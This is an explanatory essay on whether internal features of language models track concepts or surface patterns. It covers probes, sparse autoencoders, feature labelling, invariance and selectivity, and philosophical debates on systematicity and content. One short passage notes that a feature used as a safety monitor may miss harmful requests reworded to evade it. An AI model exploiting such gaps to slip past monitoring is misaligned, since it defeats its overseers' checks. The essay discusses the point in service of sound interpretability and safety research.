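# Do internal features in neural networks track concepts or surface patterns?

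## What does it mean for a feature to track a concept rather than a surface pattern?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, each of which produces intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, look for parts of these numbers that rise and fall with something a person can recognise, such as dogs in photographs or sentences about fear. They call such a part a feature and name it after whatever it seems to go with. This name can be wrong, since a feature that is active on text about fear may track fear itself or only words like "afraid" and "terrified", which appear in most such text.

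Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a language model that is active on "she was terrified" and labels it "fear". Fear is a concept, meaning a category, property or situation that can appear in many forms. The words themselves are a surface pattern, which is a property of the input's form, like its script, punctuation or layout. Whether the label is right depends on how the feature responds to other sentences.

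### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. We can treat this list, h, as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each number is called a "neuron", and neurons are often polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts instead of just one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual explanation, called superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. The survey treats this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

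For this reason researchers mostly look for directions. A direction φ is a list of weights, one per activation in h, and the sum φ · h = φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + … measures how strongly the feature is present at that token. Researchers can also add φ to h while the network runs, which is called steering, and check whether the output becomes fearful. This works for many concepts, though Barez and colleagues also list cases in which the network uses curved or interacting structures that no single direction captures. An internal state is any measurable condition inside the network while it processes an input, and even a good direction for fear may capture only one of several internal states that go with fear.

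One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. The researcher collects sentences with fear and sentences without it, records h for each, and fits the weights w and the constant c in

p = g(w · h + c)

so that p, the estimated probability of fear, comes out high for the fearful sentences and low for the rest (g squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1). An accurate probe shows that something in the activations separates the two piles of sentences. It does not show that the network itself uses that something, and it does not show that the something is fear. If every fearful sentence in the training set contains a fear word, a probe for the words does just as well. Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, raises this problem for a probe that tells "I am absolutely furious about this" from a neutral sentence, and finds that the text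 collections in common use for research on emotion in language models all mark the emotion with its words.

### Sparse autoencoders and how features get their labels

A probe needs a researcher who already has a concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a very large set. Its encoder turns h into a longer list z, and its decoder rebuilds h from z:

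z = ReLU(E h + a)

ĥ = D z + b

E and D are tables of weights, a and b are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts all of them to make the following quantity small over a large body of text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error. The term after it penalises activity in z so that most entries of z are zero for any one token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of z is one feature. Row i of E determines when feature i is active, and column i of D is the direction it adds to ĥ. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that sparsity should help because a single sentence contains few of the many concepts found in a whole body of text.

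Nothing in this training refers to fear, and the feature is labeled only afterwards. A researcher runs the network on a large corpus and picks out the texts on which feature i is most active, along with some on which it is inactive. A language model then proposes what the active texts have in common. To check the proposal, a language model marks whether further texts contain the proposed concept, and the researcher compares these marks with the feature's actual activity.

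Sometimes a feature is active on texts varied enough to make its label convincing. Peng and colleagues reproduce, from earlier work, a feature labeled "Byzantine Empire". It is active on English phrases about Constantinople and the Eastern Roman Empire, and on a French and a Spanish phrase for the same empire. No single word or spelling appears in all of them. The only evidence so far for our fear feature is a set of sentences containing "terrified" and "scared".

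Automatic labels for features are sometimes wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" that failed to activate on sentences written to fit that label. It activated instead on the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses this example to promote a better labelling method, so it is weak evidence of how common such errors are. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports "numerous" features whose automatic labels do not match what they do, and notes that their share is unclear from published showcases.

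The texts on which a feature is most active also cannot show where it should have been active but was not. To look for such failures, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature and counted how often the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that had scored well on interpretability, 82 (about 6 per cent) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation does not explain the failures, because human raters who saw the failed texts mixed in with real activating texts judged 79 per cent of them "indistinguishable" from real ones, against 83 per cent for the real texts. The failure rate is modest, but the test is mild because the new texts imitate the old ones. In the paper's example, a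 feature for watermelons, every text contains the word "watermelon", so a feature that tracked only the word would also pass.

### Inputs that separate the two readings

We can't tell from "She was terrified" whether the fear feature tracks the word "terrified" or the concept of fear, because the sentence contains both. An input with only one of them would help distinguish the two.

| Input | If the feature follows English fear words | If the feature follows fear |
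|---|---|---|
| "She was terrified." | active | active |
| "The footsteps stopped outside her door. She held her breath and felt for the phone." | quiet | active |
| "Elle avait peur." (French for "she was afraid") | quiet | active |
| "I'm afraid we're closed." | active | quiet |
| "The shop opens at nine." | quiet | quiet |

One test sentence of each kind proves little. "Elle était terrifiée" would be a poor French test because "terrifiée" shares most of its letters with "terrified". The footsteps and the held breath are stock phrases of thrillers, so a feature for thriller prose would pass that test without tracking fear. Researchers therefore need many sentences of each kind, each leaving out different cues that the feature might be tracking instead of fear.

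Some features do seem to pass some of the tests in these rows. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found a direction for "afraid" in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is active on a message that describes a break-in and a dying phone but contains no fear words. Its activity also changes when only the dose changes in a message about taking Tylenol.

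The difference matters because developers want to use features as monitors, for example to flag harmful requests. If a feature tracks only the usual wording of such requests, the monitor will miss harmful requests that are worded differently, including ones rephrased to evade it.

### Invariance and selectivity

To track a concept, a feature must be both invariant and selective. It is invariant if it responds similarly whenever the concept is present, however the surface of the input varies. It is selective if it does not activate when the concept is absent, even if the usual surface patterns are present. The footsteps and the French sentence test whether the fear feature is invariant, and "I'm afraid we're closed" tests whether it is selective.

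Either property is easy to achieve on its own. A feature that is active on every token responds to fear in every language and encoding, so it is perfectly invariant, but it tracks nothing. A feature that is active only on the exact words "she was terrified of the dog" will rarely be active where there is no fear, but it will miss nearly all expressions of fear.

*Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) turned this into a score for units in image networks. The score takes the images that activate a unit most strongly and divides the share of altered versions on which the unit still fires by the share of random images on which it fires. A unit that always fires scores 1, while one that fires on 80 per cent of the altered images and 1 per cent of random ones scores 80. For the fear feature, though, random inputs are too easy a test of selectivity. The word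 "afraid" is rare in random text, so a feature that tracked only that word would seldom fire and would look selective too. Its lack of selectivity for fear would show only on text where the word is present but fear is not.

The same paper describes a finding from neuroscience that some cells in the human brain responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry from various angles and to her written name. Goodfellow and colleagues add that, with a larger set of images, the cells might well turn out to respond to other things too. The same caution applies to artificial networks, because tests can show that a feature is invariant and selective only over the range of inputs used.

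### From surface to concept by degrees

Surface patterns and concepts are the ends of a scale. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) lists the features that are active on the token "apples" in the small language model GPT-2. One responds to tokens that end in "s". Others respond to plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits. These labels are rough because they are based on the five tokens that most activate each feature. Being a plural noun is a more abstract property than ending in "s", since "children" is also plural, but it is still a fact about language rather than about apples.

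The fear feature could respond to text at any of several levels of abstraction. It might respond to a string of letters in the Latin script. It might respond to English wording, in which case it would treat "scared" and "terrified" alike but not respond to the French "peur". It might track fear as a topic in any language, and then it should be active on "he has never been afraid in his life", which discusses fear although nobody feels it. Or it might track someone being afraid, and stay inactive on that sentence. Each level ignores more surface differences than the one before. Calling a feature "invariant" is therefore not very informative unless we specify which changes it is invariant to. For the same reason, two researchers can agree on everything a feature does but disagree about whether it tracks "fear".

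### Shared states and content

Even if the fear feature passes every test in the table, and many more like them, we still have to ask whether the network really uses a single state for fear and whether that state is *about* fear. These questions are easy to confuse. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace some of the confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for the item inside the network and for the property of the input that it corresponds to. Philosophers call the internal item, here the direction φ, the vehicle, and what it is about, if anything, its content. Using "feature" only for the vehicle rightly leaves the question of content open.

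A network that deals sensibly with fear in all its forms might then be working in any of three ways.

A network might have one state for English fear words, another for French ones, and a third for footsteps outside a door. Each state would lead to a suitable output through a separate process, and no single state would correspond to fear in general.

A network might have one shared state that different triggers all activate and that later layers use in the same way whichever trigger activated it. This state might be about fear, and that content would partly explain why the network behaves as it does.

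Or the shared state might exist, with the same causes and effects, but not represent anything. It would then have only a causal role, like a relay that closes when any of several buttons is pressed.

Tests of invariance can help show whether the state is shared, but the tools can mislead in both directions. A probe can combine three separate states into a weighted sum that looks like a single direction, even if the network never combines them. An SAE can instead miss a general concept that the network does represent. Tian and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a narrower one such as "algebra" is active in its place, so an inactive feature doesn't necessarily mean the network isn't representing the concept. If intervening to change one state alters what the network does with fear in English, in French and in the scene at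 the door, that is much stronger evidence for a shared state than correlation alone.

None of this separates a state with content from a state with only a causal role, since both would be active on the same inputs and have the same effects. Correlation doesn't help either. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Correlation alone can't determine whether the cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. Correlation also can't account for mistakes. If the fear feature is active on "I'm afraid we're closed", that seems like a mistake. But if the feature's content is simply whatever it responds to, its content is fear-or-polite-regret and the response is not a mistake (philosophers call this the disjunction problem). To call it one,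 we need an independent reason to think that the feature was about fear in the first place.

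## Does systematic behaviour across varied circumstances show that internal states have meaning?

We ordinarily explain what people do by what they believe and want, but some philosophers doubted that a science of the mind needed such explanations. In the 1970s and 1980s, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that thinking is a kind of computation, replied that psychology can't do without them. Their systematicity argument was that people behave in orderly ways across circumstances that have almost nothing physical in common, and that only the content of people's internal states connects these circumstances. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to brains, so if it works for people, it may also work for neural networks.

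### The pedestrian who dials 911

Pylyshyn's main example comes from *Computation and Cognition* (1984), and Campbell quotes it at length in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind* (1990). A pedestrian starts to cross a street. A car brakes, skids and hits a pole. The pedestrian hesitates, looks in at the driver's side, runs to a phone booth and dials 9 and then 1. Almost all of us would predict another 1, because we assume that the pedestrian thinks there is an emergency and knows the emergency number. A description of the light that reaches the pedestrian's eyes or the muscles that move the finger would include neither of these facts.

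Pylyshyn then changes the circumstances. If somebody had told the pedestrian beforehand that a television crew would be rehearsing on this street, the same light would reach the pedestrian's eyes, but we would no longer expect a call. If the pedestrian saw nothing and only heard the driver cry for help, or learned of the crash from a passer-by, the physical input would be different and we would expect the call again. And a pedestrian with an arm in a cast might ask someone else to dial, which involves different movements but is still a way of phoning for help.

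Pylyshyn accepts that physics could describe any one of these episodes from start to finish, but he objects that a separate physical description of each would miss what they have in common.

### The argument in steps

We can set the argument out as follows.

1. Many physically different circumstances (seeing a crash, hearing a cry, getting a report from a stranger) lead to behaviour that forms one pattern (getting help).
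2. In physical terms the pattern breaks up into a list of separate cases. The list has no end, because there is always another way to learn of a crash and another way to call for help.
3. If we give the internal state the same content in all these cases, such as "someone is hurt", they form one pattern again, and we can predict cases that we have not yet seen.
4. An interpretation that restores a real pattern and predicts new cases explains something that the list leaves unexplained.
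5. So the semantic interpretation does explanatory work, and this gives us a reason to accept that the states have the contents it assigns.

Step 2 relies on an older argument of Fodor's about the sciences in general, which Campbell works through using Gresham's law. If a mint values gold against silver at a different ratio from the market, coins of the undervalued metal disappear from circulation. The law covers pieces of eight in the American colonies and gold coins under James I. To state it in the language of physics, we would have to write something like

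(P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or …) causes (Q₁ or Q₂ or Q₃ or …)

where each P is a physical description of one monetary system and each Q is a physical description of what became of its coins. This list doesn't tell us what the Ps have in common. If it includes only systems that have existed, it also tells us nothing about those that might have. Fodor adds that joining laws with "or" doesn't produce a law. Sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and friction causes heat, but nobody would count "sunlight on plants or friction causes carbohydrates or heat" as a law of nature.

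I think this makes a good case for step 2, but it doesn't show that meaning is involved. Photosynthesis, another of Campbell's examples, occurs in organisms with very different physical descriptions, so a physical account of it would also turn into an endless list. Biologists recover the pattern with a more abstract description, without concluding that a leaf has states with content. LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* makes a similar point about machines: electromechanical and digital computers belong to different classes at the physical level, even if they share a more abstract description. When physics fails to capture a pattern, that shows only that we need *some* more abstract description, and Stephen Stich tries to provide one without content in his syntactic theory of mind. The case for meaning therefore has to come from step 3.

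### What an interpretation adds

*Representation in classical computational theories*, a chapter of the book *Representation Reconsidered*, explains how an interpretation can fit a purely mechanical process. A machine that holds the symbols "P" and "P > Q" might write down "Q" because of the symbols' shapes alone. If "P" stands for "it is raining", "Q" for "I need to drive to work" and ">" for "if … then", this step matches an inference that a person might make. Under this interpretation, the causal relations among the machine's states match the logical relations among their contents, so we can use the logic to predict the causes and effects. In the same way, we can predict the last digit that a pedestrian will dial if they want help and believe that dialling 911 is the way to get it, because they have a reason to finish dialling.

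Interpretation also seems to make it easier to predict which state a new circumstance will produce. Patricia Churchland, playing devil's advocate, suggested a rule that Stich later spelled out: if an *n* comes into someone's view, that person will typically come to believe that an *n* is in front of them. We can replace *n* with "computer", "fire" or "spy", whereas without content we would need a separate rule linking each kind of thing to some uninterpreted state. Stich objected that the rule is often false, since people who have never heard of computers do not come to believe that a computer is in front of them, and a spy seldom looks like one. What people come to believe depends on what they already believe. I think the objection is right, but it limits step 3 rather than refuting it. We can use the content we give to one state to make predictions only in combination with the contents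 we give to many others.

Campbell raises a more serious worry about another of Pylyshyn's examples. Mary runs out of a smoke-filled building. She would also have run out if she had heard the fire alarm or if someone had phoned to warn her. Pylyshyn says that what these events have in common is that Mary interprets each as meaning that the building is on fire. Campbell replies that this is no explanation, because we can't explain why an event made Mary believe there was a fire by saying that it was one of the events that make her believe there is a fire.

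This reply succeeds if we assign the content only after seeing what Mary did. But when we settle on an interpretation after watching her respond to smoke and alarms, we also commit ourselves to predictions about other cases. Mary should leave if she gets a warning in a language she understands, stay if the warning is in a language she doesn't, and stop hurrying if she learns that it is only a drill. Any of these predictions could be wrong. Researchers who label a feature also commit themselves to predictions that could be wrong, which is why they check the labels on further texts.

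Successful prediction may still fail to single out one interpretation. Campbell describes an electrical circuit with two switches and two lights. If a switch counts as 1 when it is down and 0 when it is up, and the lights stand for binary digits in the same way, the circuit adds:

| Switches | Lights, read as a binary number |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 00 |
| 1 and 0 | 01 |
| 0 and 1 | 01 |
| 1 and 1 | 10 |

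Campbell also interprets the circuit as a device that deals with sentences. Each switch stands for a sentence, and "down" means that the sentence is true. One light comes on when exactly one of the sentences is true, and the other when both are. Both interpretations predict every output correctly. So even if an interpretation helps explain the circuit's behaviour, step 5 needs a further reason to conclude that this interpretation, rather than the other, gives the content of the states.

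### Shea's squirrel

The argument can also be made about animals that, unlike the pedestrian and Mary, can't talk about what they believe. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. If someone saws off the branch it used yesterday, it might come along the fence today. We can explain all of these successes together by saying that the squirrel represents where things are and represents the feeder as its goal. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would be different each time, so we would again have only a list of separate explanations.

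Yetman thinks the important feature of the squirrel's behaviour is its robustness, meaning that small changes in the surroundings do not upset it, including changes that never actually happen. A squirrel that would fall off at the first gust of wind does not reach the feeder robustly, even if the air has been still all its life. Yetman also notes that a good explanation must be informative as well as unified, since "what happens, happens" covers every possible case but is useless.

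Shea holds that correct representations explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones explain why it fails. Yetman thinks this ties representation too closely to success. Suppose I use an accurate map of Toronto but line up its compass rose the wrong way round. I will keep getting lost, but I still have a map. On Yetman's view, representations make robust *behaviour* possible, and whether that behaviour succeeds also depends on how the system uses them.

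### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman builds this idea into an account of representation for networks. An internal state R of a system S represents *z*, which can be anything from a street plan to a property of the input, if it meets four conditions:

- **Information:** R carries information about *z*.
- **Exploitability:** S can exploit that information.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways that relate to *z*.
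- **Role:** R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour, which means that it is one of the causes at work in the mechanism.

Yetman claims that the four together are sufficient for representation and leaves open whether all of them are necessary.

"Information" here means mutual information, which is

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R), the entropy of R, measures how uncertain R's value is. It is the average of −log₂ p over R's possible values, weighted by p, the probability of each value. H(R | z) is the uncertainty about R that remains once we know *z*. Suppose half the texts in a collection involve fear, and a feature is active on 80 per cent of the fearful texts and 20 per cent of the others. The feature is active on half the texts overall, so H(R) is 1 bit. Once we know whether a text involves fear, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the feature carries about 0.28 bits of information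 about fear. A perfect fear feature would carry 1 bit, and an irrelevant one would carry none.

The condition is very easy to meet, because any amount of information above zero satisfies it. It is also symmetrical, since fear carries as much information about the feature as the feature carries about fear. The other three conditions have to make up for this. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but if I could use it only to mop up a spill, I couldn't exploit that information. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because I don't use the map for anything to do with ink.

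A feature that tracks only fear words would seem to meet all four conditions for representing fear. It carries information about fear, because such words appear mostly in text about fear. Later layers may use it to produce a comforting reply, and suppressing it might remove the comfort. This behaviour will also be fairly robust as long as users describe their fears in the usual words. But the feature would meet the same conditions for representing the words themselves. Yetman says the account is neutral on what language models represent, including whether they represent features of text or of the wider world. So the conditions can show that a state represents something without showing whether it represents the concept or the surface pattern.

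An earlier account by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) requires that the state be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent, which might help here. Yetman leaves this requirement out, and argues that accuracy and error do not explain success and failure by themselves, because a map that shows only the highways correctly serves a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would. This may be true, but without an account of error, the four conditions still don't let us call the fear feature's response to "I'm afraid we're closed" a mistake.

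### Can memorisation explain the same behaviour?

Yetman's case that language models have representations rests on ruling out the rival explanation that they are look-up tables. A look-up table pairs inputs with outputs, and a system that uses one retrieves its answers instead of working them out. A big enough table could perform any finite task that a system can perform with representations, and language models have billions of parameters in which to store one. Some critics have described language models in roughly this way, as systems that stitch together sequences from their training text.

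But a lookup table can only return the entries it contains. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. Yetman therefore looks for models that can handle inputs unlike any in their training data, and relies on two experiments.

In a 2023 study, Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello that listed only the moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. At its best, the network made a legal next move 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers then retrained it with a quarter of the tree of possible games removed from the training data and tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time.

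The other experiment, by Patel and Pavlick in 2022, used a GPT model already trained on ordinary text. They showed it 60 colour codes with their names, such as [255, 165, 0] for orange, all from one part of the colour spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from a different part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they paired codes and names at random. They also shifted all the pairings while keeping the relations between colours intact, so that the individual pairs were unlikely to have appeared in the training text. The model then scored 36 per cent.

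The Othello result is strong evidence that the network didn't rely on a table of memorised games. Even if a quarter of the test moves came from the missing part of the tree and every illegal move fell in that part, the network would have gone wrong there less than once in a thousand moves. But instead of a representation of the board, the network might have learned many partial rules, each of which picks out legal moves in some kinds of position. Even a simple rule can sometimes be enough. Yetman reports that late in a game almost every empty square is a legal move, and the network often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board. A high rate of legal moves therefore doesn't show how many of them depended on a representation of the board. Yetman's better evidence for such a representation comes from experiments in which changing the network's internal states changed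 its moves to match.

The colour experiment provides weaker evidence. The model got about two in three questions wrong, although the scoring was strict and rejected "wine" when the expected answer was "dark red". The most informative result is that moving the pairings around didn't reduce accuracy, which suggests that the model was using the relations between colours rather than remembered pairs. This doesn't show that the model has a single state for orange that occurs whenever orange is relevant, because all the questions had the same format and so couldn't test whether different triggers lead to the same state.

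Yetman concludes from these cases only that language models do not *always* work by look-up, and that where they don't, representations are probably involved. The cases support the first claim better than the second. For the second, Yetman says that there are no other serious contenders. One apparent contender is the fuzzy table, which groups similar inputs together and gives them similar outputs. In Yetman's example, a translation system has stored the letter pairs in "kitten" along with the French word *chaton*. When it is given the new word "kitty", most of the letter pairs match, so it outputs *chaton* again. Yetman argues that this system compares its input with stored representations of letter pairs, so the fuzzy table is a kind of representation rather than an alternative to it.

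I think Yetman is entitled to say this, but it makes the conclusion much less interesting for our purposes. "Kitchen" shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (*ki*, *it* and *en*), as many as "kitty" does. If the system's only other entry were for "cat", it would translate "kitchen" as *chaton* too. The system has representations in Yetman's sense, but they represent spelling. Showing that a network generalises beyond its training examples therefore does not rule out that it relies only on surface patterns.

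### A different argument about John and the girl

The word "systematicity" more often refers to another argument, which Fodor and Pylyshyn published in 1988. They observed that you don't find people who can think that John loves the girl but can't think that the girl loves John. They explained this by saying that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, are made of the same parts in a different arrangement. If thoughts had no parts, it would be unclear why anyone who can think one can also think the other. They said the same about inference. Anyone who can infer "Sally loves John" from "John loves Sally and Sally loves John" can also infer "John loves Sally" from it.

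That argument is based on comparing different thoughts, and its conclusion is that thoughts have structure. The argument from the emergency call is instead based on comparing different occasions, to show that the same state occurs on all of them. Either conclusion could be true without the other. A smoke alarm goes into the same state whether the smoke comes from a cigarette, a pan or a burning sofa, but that state has no parts to rearrange. A network might instead have one set of parts for English and another for French. It could then build both thoughts about John and the girl in each language, without the English and French thoughts having any state in common. So evidence that a network combines concepts in a structured way is not evidence that it uses the same state for a concept however the concept comes up.

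### One pattern, several mechanisms

The weakest point in the systematicity argument is the inference from one pattern of behaviour to one internal state. Step 3 refers to "the internal state" in all these cases, which assumes that there is only one. But the pedestrian might have three separate habits: dialling 911 on seeing a crash, on hearing cries for help, and when a stranger reports an accident. From the outside, these habits would look just like a single belief that someone is hurt.

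Yetman makes the same point with a driver called Maha. She is driving home from work on a route she knows well when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is now, but later she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. She may also have tried every road until she found the school, or followed a habit, such as always turning right, that happens to lead there. Coming home without the children would not have shown that she had no map either, because roadworks might have blocked every route. Yetman concludes that no behaviour is *diagnostic* of representation. This is a significant concession, because Yetman also thinks the purpose of representations is to explain robust behaviour.

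More varied tests help up to a point. Each new circumstance in which the pedestrian calls for help requires another habit, and the more habits we have to assume, the less plausible it is that they all happen to fit together. We could also change one thing and see how far the change spreads. Suppose the emergency number becomes 112 and we tell the pedestrian just once, after a crash. If the pedestrian later dials 112 on hearing a cry for help, the responses to the crash and the cry must have something in common, but it may be only the number. Two separate habits could rely on the same memory of the number without any shared state for "someone is hurt".

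Shortcuts can also look robust until someone tests them on cases where they fail. Yetman describes 2019 work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an earlier language model, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied partly on a rule of thumb that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other one. By this rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". The rule worked well on common test sets but failed on sentences chosen to break it. Yetman responds that robustness is always relative to a range of circumstances, so there is no fixed amount that a representation must provide. That seems right, but it lets researchers find "robust" behaviour almost anywhere by choosing an easy range.

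For these reasons Yetman turns from behaviour to the inside of the network, using probes to test the first two conditions and interventions to test the other two. Interventions under different triggers can also help show whether a state is *shared*. But an intervention that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because networks often have backup routes to the same output. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and a lightning strike at once. Removing either one would not have saved the house, even though both were causes of the fire.

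Even if the pattern comes from several separate mechanisms, the interpretation may still be useful. Campbell says he predicts a chess computer's moves by reasoning as if it thought he was about to double his rooks, although he does not believe it thinks anything. Similarly, "the pedestrian believes that someone is hurt" could accurately sum up three habits and help us predict the next call, even if no single state inside the pedestrian had that content. But to say that the belief *caused* the call, we need evidence of a single state that the interpretation describes.

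## Could states without meaning explain the same behaviour?

Suppose researchers did find a single state inside the pedestrian that leads to the call and can be set off by a crash, a cry for help or a stranger's report. They could describe this state by its causes and effects, without saying what it is about. Stephen Stich argued in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) that psychology needs only this kind of description. On his syntactic theory of mind, the laws of psychology pick out internal states only by their form and causal role.

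### Stich's syntactic theory of mind

The theory treats internal states rather like formulas in logic, which anyone can manipulate by shape alone without knowing what they mean. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, repeats his original account of how a psychologist would build such a theory:

1. Define a set of abstract formulas and the rules for constructing them.
2. For each person, pair the types of brain state that cause behaviour with formulas. The pairing can differ from person to person, because different patterns of neurons may do the same job.
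3. Use the relations among the formulas to state which brain states cause which.

One law might be that anyone who has states paired with "P" and "if P then Q" tends to acquire a state paired with "Q". This law covers every P and Q, even if they are about nothing.

Stich retells the story of Mary, who runs out of a burning building, in these terms. *Representation in classical computational theories*, by the philosopher William Ramsey, quotes part of the retelling. Mary has a long-standing "D-state", which works roughly like a desire, paired with the formula F → L. Inhaling smoke gives her a "B-state", which works roughly like a belief, paired with I. She already has a B-state paired with I → N, so she acquires one paired with N, and similar steps follow until she runs. Stich adds translations for the reader's convenience (N corresponds to the belief that there is a fire nearby), but the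 explanation doesn't depend on them.

Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, writes the general form of such a theory as one long sentence:

T[s₁, s₂, …, B(δ₁), B(δ₂), …, D(δ₁), D(δ₂), …, b₁, b₂, …]

Here each s is a stimulus at the senses, each b is a bodily movement and each δ is a formula. B(δ₁) and D(δ₁) are the belief-like and desire-like states paired with δ₁, and T stands for all the laws that connect these items. The theory defines B(δ₁) as whatever physical state has the causes and effects that T assigns to it. The formula is only a label for a causal role, so the theory doesn't require anything like a sentence in the brain, as Stich acknowledged.

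Stich had the psychology of the 1970s and early 1980s in mind, and he warns that his account doesn't fit comfortably with connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network. But if formulas only label causal roles, a number can label the role of a direction in a network's activations just as well, even though the direction is not a formula. Researchers could say that feature 4127 is active after certain inputs, makes certain other features more active and makes certain words more likely in the reply. That would describe the fear feature as a syntactic state without using the word "fear".

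### Why Stich wanted to do without content

Stich thought that ordinary judgments about content are too unstable for science. He argued that to say someone believes that *p* is to judge that their state resembles one that the speaker might express by saying "*p*". The states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the networks of other beliefs they belong to, and in what they refer to. Which similarity counts most depends on the conversation, so competent speakers may say in one context that a state clearly has a certain content and in another that it clearly doesn't. The judgment also depends on who makes it, because speakers use themselves as the standard of comparison.

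Stich's best-known case is Mrs T, an elderly woman who is gradually losing her memory. When asked what happened to President McKinley, she still says he was assassinated, but she no longer knows who McKinley was, what an assassination is or what dying is. Most people would say she no longer believes that McKinley was assassinated. Yet when told, "If McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio," she answers, "Well, then, he is buried in Ohio." The law about P and Q covers her inference, but a law about what people infer from their beliefs doesn't, because she no longer has the belief. Stich expected content-based laws to fail in the same way for young children, animals and anyone else who differs enough from the people who write the laws. If he is right, such laws should have difficulty with language models too.

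Aydede objects that Stich moves from how people *ascribe* beliefs to what beliefs are, and this seems to be a gap in the argument. A person has a definite height whatever the context, even though the word "tall" is vague and context-dependent. Ramsey notes that most theories of content now tie it to objective facts, such as causal relations, rather than to a speaker's sense of resemblance. So the case of Mrs T may show only that the way people ordinarily talk about beliefs is a poor measure of their content.

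Stich's other argument starts from the formality condition, which Fodor proposed in 1980. Under this condition, mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of representations. In a neural network, for example, the next layer multiplies the activations h by its weights, and the result is the same whether or not the numbers in h are about fear. Stich asked how Fodor could accept this condition and also hold that the laws of psychology mention content.

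He supported this with a thought experiment about an exact physical copy of himself on a distant planet. When Stich says "Eisenhower played golf", his belief is about the man whose hand he almost shook during the 1956 election campaign. The copy says the same words, but his belief is about somebody else, so its content is different. Since the same processes run in both heads, Stich concluded that a psychology of those processes does not need to take this difference into account.

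*Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways* (Devitt, 1991) reports Fodor's reply to the charge of inconsistency. That tall parents have tall children is more or less a law, and it is neither false nor useless just because the mechanism behind it is genetic and height plays no part in it. Similarly, a law could mention content even if content plays no part in the mechanism behind it. This shows that the formality condition alone can't exclude content from psychology. But as Devitt points out, anyone could rescue a bad theory by assigning it to "a different level", so content has to explain something that the lower level leaves unexplained.

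Another philosopher, Ned Block, objected that if Stich prefers syntactic laws to content-based ones because they are more precise, he should prefer the laws of physics and chemistry even more, and psychology should disappear altogether. Ramsey thinks this objection fails because Stich is comparing two ways of classifying the same symbols, not a higher level with a lower one. He also warns that it isn't enough to show that content captures patterns that syntax misses. Those patterns must also be worth having, since any classification captures patterns of its own. Sorting features by whether their index number is prime, for example, would capture some.

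### Do explanations of behaviour need content?

In a 1989 reply to Stich, the philosopher Frances Egan denied that syntactic theories capture psychological patterns that content-based theories cannot. She argued instead that content easily explains a large class of regularities in behaviour that syntactic theories appear unable to capture.

Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, gives an example that suggests why this might be so. People can greet their friend Jim by waving, saying "hi", punching him playfully on the arm or pretending to ignore him. These movements have little in common, and on another day the same punch could express irritation. Crane thinks they are all greetings because their causes share some content, such as that it's nice to see Jim again. A theory that doesn't mention content could still explain why the arm moved, but it would give no reason to group the punch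 with the wave. Stich admitted that psychology still needed a suitable way to describe behaviour without content, and he didn't supply one.

Ramsey finds this kind of argument less convincing. "Crouching low" describes a movement without mentioning beliefs, and crouching low can still be sensible. He thinks even the idea of fleeing from danger might survive, with some changes, if psychologists stopped attributing beliefs to the person who flees. Pylyshyn had argued that psychology needs content to explain why people behave rationally, but Ramsey finds the word "rational" ambiguous. It could mean following the rules of logic, which doesn't require formulas to have meaning, or it could mean acting on beliefs and desires, in which case the argument assumes what it set out to prove.

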